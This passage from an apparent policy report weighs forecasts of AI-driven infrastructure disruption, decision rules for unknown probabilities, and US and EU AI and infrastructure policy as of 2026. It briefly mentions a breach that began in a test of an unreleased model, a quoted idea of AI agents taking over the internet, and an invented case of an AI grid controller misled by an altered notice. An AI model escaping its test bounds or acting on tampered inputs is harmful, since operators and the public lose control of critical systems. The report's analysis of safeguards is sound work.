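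*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) draws on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity. The leaders unanimously expected cyberattacks on business and critical infrastructure to be constant and highly disruptive over the next 18 months, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Brace for More Outages* (2026). They compared cyber disruption to weather that people have to learn to live with.

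Unanimity is weaker evidence when people read the same reports and talk to one another. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, 50 forecasters provide about as much information as two independent ones. But the group included both AI enthusiasts and critics, so a shared commercial interest does not easily explain the agreement.

The article's details are also less alarming than its headline. In Inc. Russia's summary, the best case is regular local disruption, such as a day without banking or flights. The people interviewed did not consider a large catastrophe inevitable. An attack that blacked out a whole region would probably need state backing, and the division of the American power system among thousands of separate companies could keep the damage regional.

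Gartner, a research and consulting firm, predicts that by 2028 a misconfigured AI system could accidentally shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country, according to Express Computer. Gartner's example is a model that mistakes normal electricity demand for instability and cuts off customers. That mechanism is plausible, but Express Computer's report gives no probability or method. It also does not specify how much infrastructure would have to stop, or for how long, so it is unclear whether a one-hour regional power cut would count.

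The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks risks by how severe survey respondents expect them to be. For the next two years, respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation first, cyber insecurity sixth and adverse outcomes of AI 30th. Over ten years, they ranked adverse outcomes of AI fifth. These rankings show which risks worry respondents more but don't measure probability, so even the top risk could still be unlikely.

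Only two of the surveys considered here set a threshold in deaths. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of the national security professionals who responded saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill ten million people or more by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. Both questions cover every way in which AI could kill people, so the risk from infrastructure alone must be smaller.

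| Forecaster | Outcome | Probability | Method | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's | Payment attack costing $2.3 trillion over five years | 1 in 30 per year | Economic model | Sells insurance |
| Attar and Habib | "Economically destabilizing" attack | 1 in 3 within a year | Not explained | Invests on the forecast |
| VandeHei and Allen | Frequent, disruptive attacks within 18 months | None | Interviews | Varies by source |
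| Gartner | AI error shuts down infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028 | None | Not explained | Sells research and advice |
| Institute for Security and Technology | AI kills at least 10 million people by 2050 | At least 5%, according to 40% of respondents | Survey | Respondents work in security |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% or 12%, by group | Tournament | Some experts work on AI risk |

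These forecasts can all be right, because a year with daily outages, a banking crisis and a regional blackout would fulfil most of the near-term ones and still cause far fewer than ten million deaths. Even the "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned of in September would be less than 1% of a year's world output. *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, the Entrepreneur article that quotes him, also quotes a security executive who called his idea of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

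### The record behind the forecasts

Some of these forecasters have a track record on other questions, but none has one on infrastructure catastrophes. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts on the tournament's short-term questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to their views of long-term risk. The results are a reason to suspect that both groups underestimate how fast AI improves, but they do not show whether 2% or 12% is the better estimate of catastrophe.

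Bridgewater's forecast can soon be checked, but one year is a weak test. A year without a destabilising attack is only about one and a half times as likely under a 3% forecast as under Bridgewater's one-in-three forecast. An attack would be stronger evidence, since it is 11 times as likely under Bridgewater's forecast as under the 3% one. Even then, people would first have to agree on what counts as destabilising.

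Forecasts without numbers are hard to score, as older warnings show. In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling officials that its Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Attar and Habib describe a wave of damaging attacks on financial institutions in Japan and South Korea in 2026, which fits the warning, but nothing on the scale of Lloyd's scenario has happened. The warning may also have helped prevent worse attacks, because Anthropic restricted access to the model and gave defenders a head start. In August, more than 100 companies said in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many signatories know the technology well, but some sell the defences they recommend.

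Such numbers are more reliable for comparing choices than for stating how large a risk is. In the insurer's example, moving 300 of the 600 exposed firms to different software would halve the expected loss from the shared-software attack, whatever its probability. But whether the move is worth the cost depends on that probability, since the saving is $42 million a year if the chance of the attack is 1 in 200 and $168 million if it is 1 in 50.

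## Methods for deciding when probabilities are unknown

Operators have to decide whether to prepare for a cascade even when they cannot say how likely one is. Suppose a utility could install manual controls as a fallback for its automatic system. The controls cost 2 units of money and would cut the loss in a cascade from 100 units to 20. If p is the chance of a cascade during the life of the controls, the utility's expected cost is 100p without them and 2 + 20p with them. Installing the controls therefore has the lower expected cost if p is above 2.5%.

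The utility only needs to know whether p is above 2.5%, not its exact value. Expert estimates of 5% and 30% differ sixfold, but the utility should buy the fallback in either case. Under deep uncertainty, however, estimates can easily fall on both sides of 2.5%, and then the calculation does not settle the decision. The other numbers may be just as doubtful. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of cybersecurity decisions, notes that defenders often lack accurate estimates of how well a control works and how much an attack would cost.

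### Choosing by regret

Regret is how much worse the outcome of a choice is than the outcome of the best choice for what actually happened. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Choice | Cost without a cascade | Cost in a cascade | Regret without a cascade | Regret in a cascade | Worst regret |
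|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 2 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No fallback | 0 | 100 | 0 | 78 | 78 |

A utility that follows this rule buys the fallback without estimating p, but it still has to know how well the fallback works. If the manual controls cut the loss only to 99, a cascade costs 101 with them and 100 without. Buying them is then worse whether or not a cascade happens, so both the regret rule and expected cost reject them. The expected saving is p multiplied by the loss avoided, so overestimating the effectiveness by half inflates the saving as much as overestimating the probability by half.

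A more cautious rule, minimax cost, chooses the option with the lowest worst cost. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer the regret rule. If the fallback cut the loss to 97, its worst cost would be 99, compared with 100 for doing nothing, so the minimax cost rule would favour it even though it would save only one unit in a disaster. Its worst regret would be 2, compared with 1 for doing nothing, so the regret rule would reject it.

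The regret rule also gives odd results. With two options and two outcomes, it gives the same answer as assuming each outcome has a 50% chance. If the original fallback cost 30 instead of 2, the worst regret would be 30 with it and 50 without it, so the rule would still favour buying it. If the real chance of a cascade were 1%, the utility would be spending 30 to save an average of 0.8.

Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose the utility could also sell its existing safety equipment, which would earn 90 if there is no cascade and cost 200 if there is. The worst regret is then 90 for doing nothing, 92 for the original fallback and 178 for the sale, so the rule switches from the fallback to doing nothing. Anderson and Zachary warn that a company bidding for public money could exploit this by submitting a proposal designed to make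 another one look better.

### Running a plan through many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed looking for plans that do reasonably well in a wide range of futures instead of the best plan for the most likely one. This led to robust decision making, a method in which analysts start with a plan and search for the conditions under which it fails.

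The decision-makers first agree on their aims, options and uncertainties, and on a model that connects them. The utility might aim for the fallback to save more on average than it costs. It is uncertain how likely a cascade is and how much loss would remain with the fallback in place.

Analysts then test each option under many combinations of assumptions. Real studies use hundreds or thousands, but 16 are enough to illustrate the method. The table gives the fallback's average saving before subtracting its cost of 2.

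| Chance of a cascade | Remaining loss 20 | Remaining loss 50 | Remaining loss 85 | Remaining loss 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Next, they look for what the failures have in common. The fallback is worthwhile in four of the 16 futures. In all four, the chance is at least 5% and the remaining loss is 50 or less.

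Finally, they revise the plan and test it again. Suppose regular drills would add 0.4 to the cost and limit the remaining loss to 40. The fallback with drills is worth its cost in eight futures, and in all the others the chance of a cascade is 2% or less. The utility no longer has to worry about whether the fallback will work, so its decision depends only on how likely a cascade is.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using more groundwater and recycled water and did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. Most of the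 failures occurred when three of the six uncertain factors coincided: at least 10% less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

RAND also used the method on a risk from deliberate attackers. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and two government bodies had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the effect on taxpayers depended mainly on two: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses Congress would cover afterwards. The two bodies had assumed that Congress would cover none. At almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee saved money. Both accounts of the method's success come from RAND itself, but the insurance result is easy to check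 because readers who think Congress would refuse to help can see that the conclusion changes.

### Plans that change on a signal

A plan can also set out in advance how it could be revised. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues map out sequences of actions and the points at which planners could switch between them. Planners track measurements called signposts, such as demand or sea level, and switch actions when one reaches a preset trigger.

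In the adaptive version of its plan, the California water agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a threshold. In the model, this reduced the number of failures from about 120 to about 30, even though the agency's immediate actions stayed the same. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored water from wet years, reducing failures to 25. These results assume that managers would act when the gap passed the threshold.

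The trigger has to come early enough for the fallback to be installed before it is needed. Suppose the chance of a cascade is now 0.5% and doubles every year. It will pass the fallback's threshold of 2.5% in about two years and four months. If installation takes a year, the utility has to order when the chance reaches 1.25%, half the threshold. If installation takes three years, it is already too late. Nobody can measure this chance directly, so the utility would have to watch related quantities, such as near misses, how quickly attackers exploit new vulnerabilities, or the number of staff who can run equipment by hand. AI-accelerated change makes such plans harder to use because it may cut the warning a signpost gives from years to months.

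The Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people, is a recent large example of planning without known probabilities. The US government tested each option for running the river's two main reservoirs against 400 possible sequences of river flow (Callihan, *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*, 2026). The sequences came from four methods of projecting flows. They were meant to find conditions that lead to bad results, not to predict the future (Maven's Notebook, *A new lens on the Colorado River*, 2025).

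In August, the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework for operating Colorado River reservoirs. Under the framework, described in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), officials will normally write new operating rules every two years, within fixed limits. If they expect Lake Mead to fall below 1,000 feet above sea level, they must consult on further cuts to water deliveries. The EIS also found that in the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

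Flexibility makes it harder for the people who depend on the plan to prepare. In Becker's *Federal Colorado River plan leaves states guessing every two years*, a manager at Southern California's main water wholesaler says the wholesaler can cope with a known cut but cannot plan around a possible new one every two years. New reservoirs and pipelines typically take decades to build. The short intervals also reflect politics, since the government turned to them after the seven states in the river basin failed to agree on anything longer.

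### Probabilities by another route

The main objection to all these methods is that whoever chooses the futures makes a judgement about probability without admitting it. In the 16-future example, an analyst who considered only chances of 1% or less would have found that the fallback was never worthwhile.

Anderson and Zachary describe how Britain's electricity grid operator used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The operator considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, but two extreme variations alone determined the answer, 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 scenarios could have changed without affecting the result, as long as they stayed between those two. The operator assigned no probabilities, but deciding which extreme cases were worth including had much the same effect. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) also describes this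 approach as a deliberate attempt to avoid probabilities, and criticises it because the regret rule gives unlikely scenarios as much weight as likely ones.

The Colorado study drew the same objection. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported that some experts thought the flow estimates in the January draft did not allow for future scarcity. If the 400 futures leave out the worst plausible ones, a plan's survival in most of them is less reassuring.

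Defenders of robust decision making can reply that its most useful result is the boundary between success and failure, not the number of futures on each side. The original fallback is worthwhile when p times the loss avoided is more than 2, whichever futures the analyst tries. People can then argue about which side of the boundary they are on. This is a good answer for factors in the model, but not for one that everyone left out, such as a hidden link between two networks.

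Analysts can also use the little they do know about probabilities. Anderson and Zachary suggest grouping extreme scenarios around more ordinary ones and requiring each extreme scenario to be less likely than the ordinary one it is grouped with. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a cascade is at most 5%. For the fallback that costs 30, the worst average regret is then 30 with it and 2.5 without it, so the utility should not buy it. For the fallback that costs 2, the figures are 2 and 3.9, so the utility should buy it. A rough upper limit on p is therefore enough to correct the rule's mistaken advice to buy the expensive fallback while keeping its good advice to buy the cheap one.

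### Stress tests, and what they can measure

A stress test puts a system or a plan under severe conditions to see whether it still works. The utility could switch off the automatic system at one substation and have staff run it by hand for a day. This would give evidence of whether the fallback works, but would not reveal the chance of a cascade.

That evidence can be worth more than it costs. Suppose the chance of a cascade is 4%, and the utility thinks it equally likely that the fallback would cut the loss to 20 or only to 99. The average saving is 1.62, less than the fallback's cost of 2, so the utility should not buy it. Suppose, however, that a trial costing 0.1 would show which is true. There is a 50% chance it would show that the fallback works, in which case the utility would buy it and gain 1.2 on average. The trial is therefore worth 0.6, six times its cost. A one-day trial could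 still miss problems that appear only in a long or widespread outage.

For AI, stress tests have mostly been exercises with people. Rich Girven reports that RAND ran 52 sessions based on nine AI crises, including a cyberattack, and that participants spent more than 1,400 hours on them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which players took the part of senior US security officials and had to recommend a response. Such exercises can show that a government has no plan for a situation or that two agencies each expect the other to act. They cover few situations, though, and players may behave differently when nothing real is at stake.

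Analysts have hardly used robust decision making for AI policy. The essay *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* notes that there are many forecasts and scenarios, but its author had not seen anyone test AI policies across thousands of computer-generated futures. The cascade models would be a natural place to start. Analysts could vary the average number of further failures, the share of failures with a common cause and the time needed to isolate a fault, then look for combinations in which a proposed safeguard stops working.

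### How much to pay to avoid the worst

Some economists and lawyers argue that catastrophes need a separate decision rule. The economist Martin Weitzman made the most radical version of this argument in a 2009 paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" states that, under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of protecting against a catastrophe is infinite.

The argument combines a heavy-tailed distribution with the idea that extra money is worth more to people who have less. Suppose each tenfold fall in a society's consumption is ten times less likely than the one before, but makes an extra unit of consumption 100 times more valuable. Each step adds ten times as much as the last to the expected value of that extra unit, so the total grows without limit. On these assumptions, people today should be willing to give up almost everything to provide for the worst futures.

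William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if probabilities fall slowly enough as losses grow, and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without bound as consumption approaches zero. The assumption about value also implies that people would pay enormous sums to remove even a minute risk of losing everything, which nobody does. Weitzman accepted that a limit on the possible loss removes the infinity, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen.

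Nordhaus seems right that a government cannot use Weitzman's dismal theorem to decide how much to spend. Weitzman's warning still matters, because an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes may be leaving out most of the expected harm. Even then, a safeguard is worth buying only if it works in those outcomes.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a more practical rule in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He rejects the broad precautionary principle, which calls for action against any possible harm, because action also carries risks, so the principle would forbid both acting and not acting. He defends a narrower version, under which regulators may give special weight to a catastrophic worst case if they cannot reliably estimate its probability, but must still consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. The original fallback easily meets this standard, since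 it is cheap and introduces no obvious danger.

Slowing down AI is a harder case, because it would also slow improvements to defenders' tools. If a pause lowered the chance of a cascade from new kinds of attack by one percentage point but raised the chance from unrepaired old flaws by two, it would make a cascade more likely. The net effect depends on what limits defenders. Open-source maintainers already have a large backlog of reported flaws, so a short pause in building better flaw-finding tools might do them little harm. It could do more harm to companies that can patch their own code quickly, or if attackers kept improving their tools during the pause. A more selective precaution is to give defenders a new model before everyone else, which slows attackers more than it slows repair.

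### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

Governments may not need a special rule to justify spending more on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the standard cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety. They count only events that would kill at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters as possible causes.

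One cost-benefit analysis proposes measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and assumes that they would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

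The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest number, because nobody has measured it. The benefits would still exceed the costs if the true reduction were somewhat smaller, but not if it were below about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think the real reduction is nearer 0.5 points. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, so the total is not an estimate of what governments should spend on power grids or satellites.

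The same method does work for infrastructure. If preventing one death is worth $7 million, preventing the 50,000 or so deaths estimated earlier for a month-long regional blackout would be worth $350 billion. A measure that lowered the yearly chance of such a blackout by one in 1,000 would be worth $350 million a year, before counting economic losses.

Another of their arguments doesn't require forecasting catastrophes. They point out that their pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they prevented only pandemics like COVID-19, whose frequency is roughly known. Similarly, if the fallback saved one unit in each ordinary outage and the utility expected two such outages, it would cover its cost even if no cascade occurred.

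### Matching the method to the decision

Listing outcomes and their probabilities becomes less useful as the future becomes more uncertain. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that planners should then explore one step at a time and, when even that is too uncertain, prepare for outcomes instead. How easily a decision can be undone matters as much as how uncertain the future is.

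For a reversible setting, such as how much load an AI controller may switch without approval, a utility can usually start small, measure the results and compare expected costs. Its own records will soon be better evidence than any scenario. This approach requires the damage to be reversible as well as the setting. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its faulty file, but that did not repair the computers the file had already crashed. A supplier should therefore try a change at a few sites before sending it to all of them.

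Robust decision making and adaptive pathways suit a thirty-year investment, such as a substation for new data centres, because demand may grow greatly or developers may cancel their projects. The owner could buy enough land for a large substation but install only some of the transformers, then order more when signed contracts reach a preset level. Minimax regret is a useful check on this plan if the owner tests whether one extreme scenario determines the result.

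Publishing a powerful AI model for anyone to download is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies. Signposts that reveal harm after release come too late, so stress tests have to be done before it. Sunstein's rule applies most strongly in this case. Waiting can be worthwhile even if immediate release would bring a gain on average. Suppose release brings a benefit of 12 and has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, for an average gain of 2. If a year of testing costs 1 and would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer can release it only if it is safe, and the average gain rises to 9.8. The advantage of waiting shrinks if the tests miss some dangers or if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

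## Policy responses and the evidence behind them

As of December 2026, US federal policy on powerful AI models is almost entirely voluntary. The European Union and a few US states have binding rules for developers, and other laws bind the companies that run power grids, banks and satellites. Measures can act before a developer releases a model, inside the infrastructure, or after something has failed. Later measures protect against more causes of failure. For example, a backup generator works the same way after a storm, a bad update or an AI-driven attack.

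### Before release

#### Testing and early access for defenders

The main federal measure is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers may let the government examine their most capable models before release. The government then gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). A draft had allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14. The order rules out a mandatory licence (National Law Review, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

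The administration finished the testing framework by early August but has kept it secret. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies do not have to publish the results or disclose whether they took part.

AISI's cyber ranges are good evidence that testing can detect a jump in ability before the public gets a model. The dispute is about what officials do with the results. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the case for review but objects that a process without published thresholds depends on relationships and politics. De Mooy answers the concern that publishing tests would reveal security secrets by pointing to export controls. Their thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, have long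 been public while the assessment methods stayed classified, and the same division would work for AI.

After the government's review, trusted partners get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The value of their head start depends on how quickly fixes reach users. If half of the users still without a fix install it every 30 days, a 60-day head start still leaves a quarter of all users exposed. Restricting access also gives defenders only limited time, since AISI estimates that downloadable models are only four to seven months behind.

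Early access may also favour large companies over small water utilities. The order partly addresses this by expanding state and local authorities' access to AI defence tools, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). It also sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress pay for security work by local utilities, small businesses and open-source developers.

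#### The "limited window" letter

On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many other organisations warned of a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urges every organisation to treat defence almost like an emergency. It calls on AI companies to give funding and hands-on help to operators with small budgets. It also says that operators should use another protection, and check that it works, where a patch would interrupt an essential service.

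The letter doesn't commit anyone to a funding amount or a deadline. But much of the advice is sound even if the forecast is wrong. For example, stronger login checks would have blocked the route that attackers used against Poland's wind and solar farms.

#### Slowing frontier development

CBS News reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms. They propose setting thresholds in advance for dangerous automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

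A pause helps infrastructure only if people can use the time to make repairs. At the rate maintainers patched the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported in 2026, they would fix about 600 during a six-month pause, or 13% of November's backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Funding maintainers would probably help more, and a pause without that funding would achieve little for this software.

A pause in one country would leave foreign developers free to continue. To limit such problems, Fist and colleagues favour measures that do not disadvantage cautious companies and countries, and that have few drawbacks or clear benefits even if automated research proves less dangerous than feared. Better government monitoring of AI research meets these criteria more easily than a general pause.

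Congress is also considering a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, but it would probably not have applied to that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

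An order to shut down an AI model would cut off every operator that relied on it at the same time. De Mooy reports that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in mid-2026. Governments that create a legal power to issue such orders should therefore also require infrastructure operators to have a fallback.

#### Duties for developers

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, secure them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. More efficient training could produce a dangerous model below that threshold, but the Commission can add such models individually. A voluntary code that OpenAI,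 Anthropic and Google have signed gives companies two days to report that a model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has also added independent audits.

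Reporting by developers is useful because they sometimes see activity that nobody else can. For example, only Anthropic could watch the 2025 spying campaign from inside its service. Outside checks matter too, because companies' figures are not always reliable, as the disputed severity ratings in the Glasswing data show.

Industry groups want one federal law to replace the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so it provides little evidence about safety reports. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead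 on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that inconsistent laws burden small businesses. That is a fair point about consumer laws, but California's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A bipartisan draft AI bill in June would have blocked state rules for three years, and a safety group called it too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft led to the FRONTIER Act. One of the act's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan's Republican co-author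 has not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported, and no court can enforce it. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays may also avoid unwelcome findings. So far, the accord does not show that the companies' models are safer. It could still help if the companies publish what the auditors find, because investors and lawmakers could then check whether the companies kept their promises.

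### Inside infrastructure

#### Europe's laws for operators

EU laws cover different parts of the problem. The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers threats of every kind, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to finance.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of AI safety components in power, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure | Testing, documentation and human oversight | The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 |
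| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Security measures, and a first warning within 24 hours of a serious incident | In force, though many countries were late to adopt it |
| Critical entities directive | Organisations that governments name as critical in 11 sectors | Risk assessments and resilience plans | Governments had to name them by July 2026, so many plans are due in 2027 |
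| DORA | Financial firms and their most important technology suppliers | Tested backups and plans for leaving a supplier | In force since January 2025 |

The value of the last three laws does not depend on how large AI's role is. A bank that has practised working without its cloud provider is better prepared for an outage like the one at AWS in 2025, whatever the cause. DORA also lets supervisors examine major cloud companies directly, which addresses the faults that many banks share. However, many of the duties in these laws are to produce plans and assessments, and a company can write a good plan without being able to carry it out.

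The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were not ready. The delay may still have effects after the rules start to apply, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs an AI controller in early 2027 might therefore run it for many years without having to follow the rules.

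#### What an AI controller may do

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to understand a system's risks before installing it, keep people responsible for its decisions, and make sure it can fail safely. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, but buyers can write it into contracts. The UK trade body techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* recommends using contracts this way, because most operators buy their AI rather than build it.

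Sharma and Pursiainen set out how much freedom software should have in each kind of task. It may balance a grid's load within milliseconds, because people are too slow, but only within preset limits and with a fallback. In steady operation, a person supervises and can take over. When restoring service after a failure, the software must wait for approval before each important step. In a crisis, people set the goals and the limits.

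The Iberian blackout supports the first of these rules, since the grid collapsed in under half a minute. Human approval is the weak point, because an operator who receives hundreds of alerts may approve everything. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that such systems can overload people. A simple non-AI safety device can help by blocking any command outside fixed limits. In the invented case of the false power-line notice, such a device would have blocked the unsafe command, provided its limit came from the original engineering records rather than the altered notice.

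*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists ten principles for AI agents, based on work by more than 100 contributors. Two of them, giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it, are practical today. Another, keeping groups of agents stable, is still largely a research problem, so operators should be cautious about letting several agents control the same equipment.

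#### Carnegie's argument about timing

Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, companies and other organisations hold AI in infrastructure to the standards that engineers already apply when they add new technology to critical systems. Their main point is that today's large investments could pay for safeguards that would be much harder to add later.

Germany's experience with solar panels supports the case for acting early, because owners had to change the settings on more than 300,000 systems after installation. But regulators who act early may impose safeguards that do not suit later designs. The case is therefore strongest for choices that are hard to reverse, such as removing manual controls or dismissing the staff who can use them, and weaker for software settings that an operator can change in a few hours.

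OT Cyber Coalition members make 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including stronger basic security, which is useful with or without AI, and more use of AI defences in industrial systems.

#### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants the US government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. The group's test would designate a sector only if disrupting it would cause debilitating harm, existing rules are inadequate, and coordination would offer real benefits. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) adds that CISA would lead the security work, although the Commerce and Treasury departments already play large roles in AI policy.

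The evidence for the first condition is mixed. Virginia's data centres disturbed the grid in July, but the cause was a sudden drop in electricity demand, not a loss of AI services. The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models caused no known infrastructure disaster, which suggests that operators could still manage without them. That may change as operators rely more on AI. Designation now would give them time to prepare, but it would do little without money or clear duties.

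#### Updates and suppliers

A supplier can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a small group first. If an update crashes one computer in 1,000, the chance of at least one crash is 63% in a first group of 1,000 computers and over 99% in a group of 5,000. CrowdStrike's file crashed so many machines that even a much smaller group would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its outage, but few laws explicitly require them.

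Staging an update leaves most users unprotected for longer. This is dangerous if attackers are already using the flaw, so suppliers need a faster schedule for urgent fixes. Staging also misses faults that appear only in rare conditions. Microsoft's gateway code, for example, ran for more than three months before it caused serious trouble.

Using several suppliers reduces the risk of depending on one. For example, one AI provider sharply cut a start-up's direct access to its models with less than five days' notice. Mukkamala cites figures that put the three largest cloud providers at about 67% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, and an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs.

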